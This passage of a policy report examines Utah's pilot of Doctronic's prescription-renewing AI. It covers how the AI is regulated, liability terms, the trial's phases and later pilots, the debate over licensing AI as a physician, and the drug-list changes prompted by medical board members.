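Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation when Mello's article appeared in March, but it has since started one. The evaluation should be much more informative than the company's own figures, especially if the evaluators track patients' outcomes as well as whether doctors agree with the AI.

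### A doctor or a device?

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think it is a medical device, which the FDA would regulate. The executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the agency's permission. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

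The company's position may spare it a federal review, but it strengthens the licensing board's complaint. If the AI is practising medicine, the board had a good claim to be heard before the launch, because it advises the state on who may practise. If the AI is a device, the board's claim is weaker, but a state waiver cannot replace any FDA permission the product needs.

Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Yet its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals made in the trial. The company that makes the autonomous eye test had accepted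 liability from the start.

### The trial by late 2026

Seven months after the announcement, Doctronic was still in phase one. Officials had said that the AI must show consistent safety before moving on, so either it had not yet reached 250 patients or the state was not satisfied with its safety. The contract was to run for 12 months from 24 October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year.

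Utah approved more pilots before the results were in. The most ambitious is from Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who have not had a prescription before. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. By the same arithmetic as before, 100 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 3%. But a poor choice of acne cream usually does much less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so a smaller first stage is defensible. The AI can also choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills.

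The other two new pilots had not begun by 8 October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. The state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

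### Should AI have a licence?

Utah's waivers are temporary and vary by company, but some legislators want permanent rules. Tyroch's resolution for the AMA's June meeting lists two proposals that alarmed its supporters. One is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill to explore letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs. The other is a model law for autonomous AI providers from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

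Some people who are wary of the Utah trial also support licensing AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human, and that AI should have to meet common standards as doctors do. The rules for Doctronic and Legion support his argument, since only one of the two companies has to reach stated scores. Utah officials have suggested a physician-style licence as a long-term possibility. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules. The FDA's discussion paper on testing AI's competence makes a similar comparison with doctors.

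The comparison with doctors has limits. A medical licence covers a wide range of work, partly because people expect doctors to recognise what they cannot do. Software that renews blood-pressure pills safely may be useless at diagnosing a rash, and after an update it may behave differently from the version that passed the test. A fault in the software would also affect every patient who uses it. Lawmakers could deal with this by licensing one version for one task, but such a licence would closely resemble permission to sell a medical device.

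Tyroch proposed that the AMA write two model laws. One would declare that AI will not be used as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The other would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state boards, from enabling independent licences for AI. The second law would probably have little effect on its own, because legislators in Iowa or Idaho could create such a licence without the federation's help.

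The directive that AMA delegates adopted in June is milder than Tyroch's first proposal, because it lets AI do some of the work under the treating physician's direction. Doctronic's phase one might satisfy the directive, but phase three probably would not, because no treating physician directs each renewal. In August the AMA objected to calling AI a doctor, and by November it had also rejected licensing AI as a physician.

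Refusing AI a licence or a title would not stop Utah's trial, because Doctronic has neither and operates under a waiver. Refusal could also leave medical boards with less power, since a board that licensed an AI could set conditions and withdraw the licence, while Utah's board could only advise. To keep physicians in charge, the AMA would also need states to limit what their waivers can permit, which the June directive might achieve if legislatures acted on it.

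### How much the doctors changed

The licensing board failed to stop the trial, but there is strong evidence that its members changed it. In the May memorandum, officials cited public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs. They then proposed several changes:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.
- It should ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal, and have recent blood tests on file.
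- It should not renew short courses of steroids by itself.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at about three months.

The evidence of influence is about as clear as the wording and timing checks can provide, because the officials named the source of the concerns. Authorship of the memorandum is less clear, since the office wrote it after consulting clinical experts. The state's slides later listed one drug removed and clearer procedures for others. The board's formal letter had not named any drugs, so specific criticism by individual members seems to have achieved more than the board's demand for suspension.

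Officials made a weaker concession on medical records. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain a patient's records, or have one of its doctors speak to the patient, before any renewal. The state proposed only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these steps and record why any patient declined. Officials argued that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, and that the trial's drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the blood tests they proposed in the same memorandum.

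The board's complaint about consultation also seems to have led to more of it. The office set up a joint working group with the board and asked for its help in evaluating about 40 new proposals. Nolla worked with the board before launching. The office now keeps a roster of clinicians to review proposals and may share applications with licensing boards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Contact Us*. Officials had promised to involve the board more even before it sent its letter, but members were already complaining by then, so the promise may have been a response to them.

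Mello is a more likely source of the changes on liability and independent evaluation. She raised both in March, a month before the board's letter and three months before the American College of Physicians wrote. The state now lists her among its health AI advisers.

The AMA's national campaign shows little sign of having affected Utah, which approved Nolla's pilot after the June directive. Doctronic has held talks with Arizona and Wyoming about operating there.
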